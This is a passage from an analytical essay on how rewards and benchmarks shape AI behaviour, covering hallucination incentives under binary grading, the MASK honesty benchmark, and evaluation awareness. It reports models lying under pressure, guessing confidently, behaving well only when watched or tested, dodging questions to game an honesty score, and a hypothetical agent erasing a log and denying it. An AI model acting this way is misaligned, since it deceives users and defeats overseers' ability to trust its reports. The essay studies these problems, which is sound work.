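The reward has to measure how good the result was, though. If the developer gives 1 point for choosing the drug that was in fact best and 0 otherwise, A scores 0, B and C each average 0.5, and the system will learn to gamble on B or C. The fact-relative verdict of right or wrong is therefore a bad training signal, even though the actual value of the result is a good one. A reward based on how far each choice fell short of the best would work as well as the actual value, for the same reason that an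 objectivist who minimizes expected shortfall chooses drug A.

The frequencies in the training data may differ from those the system encounters later. If drug B cured 99% of the patients in training, the system would learn to give it, since B would score 89. In a hospital where B cures only half the patients, the same policy would score −450. Choosing B would be reasonable based on the training data, but not based on what doctors at the new hospital know. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of change, called distribution shift, among the ordinary causes of errors in language models.

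Training may also miss rare disasters. If drug B cures 97% of patients and kills the rest, its expected utility is 67, so A is still better. But a system that tries B on 20 patients has about a 54% chance of seeing no deaths. It would then estimate B's value at 100 and prefer it to A.

A leak in the training data can instead give the system too much information. Suppose each training record includes a later pharmacy order that shows which drug cured the patient. The system will learn to read the order and will score 100 in training. But when a new patient arrives, the order won't exist yet, and the system won't have learned what to do without it.

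The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy, which it may not do if the system never tries drug A. And it assumes that the reward is the true value of the result, when in practice the reward often comes from another model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a training method in which a language model judges how severe undesirable behaviour was and lowers the reward accordingly. The trained model then learns to avoid the behaviour the judge detects, which may not be quite what the developers wanted to discourage, because model judges sometimes fail to detect bad reasoning behind a correct result.

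Even with perfect rewards, averaging selects for behaviour, not motives. A hostile agent that gives drug A because someone is watching earns the same reward of 80 as a careful agent.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The same all-or-nothing reward would teach a doctor to gamble. "I don't know" is like drug A because it's never in fact the best answer but can be the most sensible one.

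If a model's best guess has probability p of being correct, guessing has an expected score of p. Admitting ignorance scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, prove that under this kind of grading it's never optimal to abstain, whatever the model believes about the answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

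They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing has an expected score of:

p − k × (1 − p)

This is above 0 only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). To set a threshold of t, the penalty should be t / (1 − t):

| Answer only if more than this confident | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
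| 0.9 | 9 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each can answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first leaves the other 40 unanswered, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Without a penalty, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the second loses 90 points for its 30 errors and scores −20, while the first still scores 60.

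The penalty applies even if a model's overconfidence is sincere. If a model is 99% sure of answers that are right only half the time, then by its own beliefs it ought to answer, but it averages 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 on those questions. Over many questions, the model scores best if its confidence matches how often it is right. Like reinforcement learning with true values, this scoring rule uses the facts about each answer and ends up favouring the evidence-relative standard.

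Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's repair to a piece of software passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than it gave to a decent answer containing invented facts. They therefore doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination will help much, because a model that honestly reports uncertainty would still score worse on most of the tests that developers compete on.

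Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer because the right level of caution depends on it. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If it's stated, a single model can adapt and do best under all of them. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error would do, but they think this is impractical because the harm differs so much between users. They also admit that sorting every reply into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. It treats a slightly wrong date the same as a fatal dosage error, and leaves out useful replies such as a hedged answer or a question to the user.

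A mistake in the answer key matters more when wrong answers lose points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which compares ways of teaching models to abstain, warns that a test requiring an exact match can reject a valid answer that is missing from the key. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, such a rejection lowers the model's score by 4 points, compared with 1 point if there were no penalty. If the key is missing a tenth of valid answers, a model should answer only when it is more than about 83% confident, rather than the 75% given in the instructions.

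A later version of the argument appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Hallucination was still a problem in July, when Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often. Anthropic's testers found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

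Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) shows how much the scoring rule matters. When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, which accounted for both, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. It would have looked like a clear improvement if the test had counted only correct answers. Suppose a new model gives 6 more correct answers and 5 more wrong ones than the old model. Its score rises by 6 points if errors carry no penalty, rises by 1 if the penalty is 1 point per error, and falls by 9 if the penalty is 3.

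### Scoring honesty against the model's own beliefs

A wrong answer may be an honest mistake or a lie, and comparing it only with the truth doesn't show which. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *The MASK Benchmark*. They count a model as lying if it makes a statement that conflicts with its belief, in order to get someone to accept the statement as true. They count it as inaccurate if its belief is false.

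Suppose that drug B is in fact fatal:

| What the model believes about B | What it says about B | Honest? | Accurate belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Fatal | Yes | Yes |
| A cure | A cure | Yes | No |
| Fatal | A cure | No | Yes |
| A cure | Fatal | No | No |

In the last row, the model says something it believes is false but that happens to be true. The statement might save a patient's life, much as the hostile agent cured John by accident, but it still counts as dishonest.

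The test has 1,500 examples, each about a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Separately, researchers ask it about the same claim three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the claim is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no clear belief and can't be lying. Another language model works out what each reply asserts, and a program compares the results. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated verdict 86.4% of the time.

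In the first results, from early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate but tended to be less honest. When researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, it often admitted it, and its replies matched the test's verdict in 83.6% of cases.

Some of these lies may have been closer to acting. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy* newsletter objected that capable models may just be better at playing whatever role a prompt gives them. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious fiction, but they designed the situations to involve an intent to mislead and did not check each reply for it.

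The main score also rewards evasion, because a model that dodges every question never lies and so gets a perfect result. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its authors defended this by saying that the test is about lies of commission. *Smarter Models Lie Less* argues that the public ranking should instead use the share of honest answers, since models that become more evasive or less consistent haven't improved. That seems right if people will use the score to decide which model to trust.

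Scores have improved a great deal since then. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty, Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%. In 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, set a limit of 50% for dishonesty in its safety framework. A week later, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced lying. By 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gave dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. But xAI had stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from better models.

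Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeyed instructions to say things it knew to be false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm. If it was right to expect little harm and some benefit, making those statements could be what it ought to do in the belief-relative sense. The MASK benchmark would still count them as lies, because it compares each statement with the model's belief and ignores the consequences.

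A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic replaced with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The audit covered many kinds of behaviour besides lying, and Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. The finding is still a reason to be careful when interpreting a very good honesty score.

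Using a score like this as a training reward would also be a problem, because a model rewarded for giving the same answer under pressure as in a neutral setting can earn the reward by telling the truth both times or by telling the same lie both times. Developers can catch consistent lies by also scoring accuracy, as MASK does, but only where they already know the truth. If an agent erases a log and says under every kind of questioning that it never touched the log, its statement will match the belief attributed to it, and there may be no log left to check either against.
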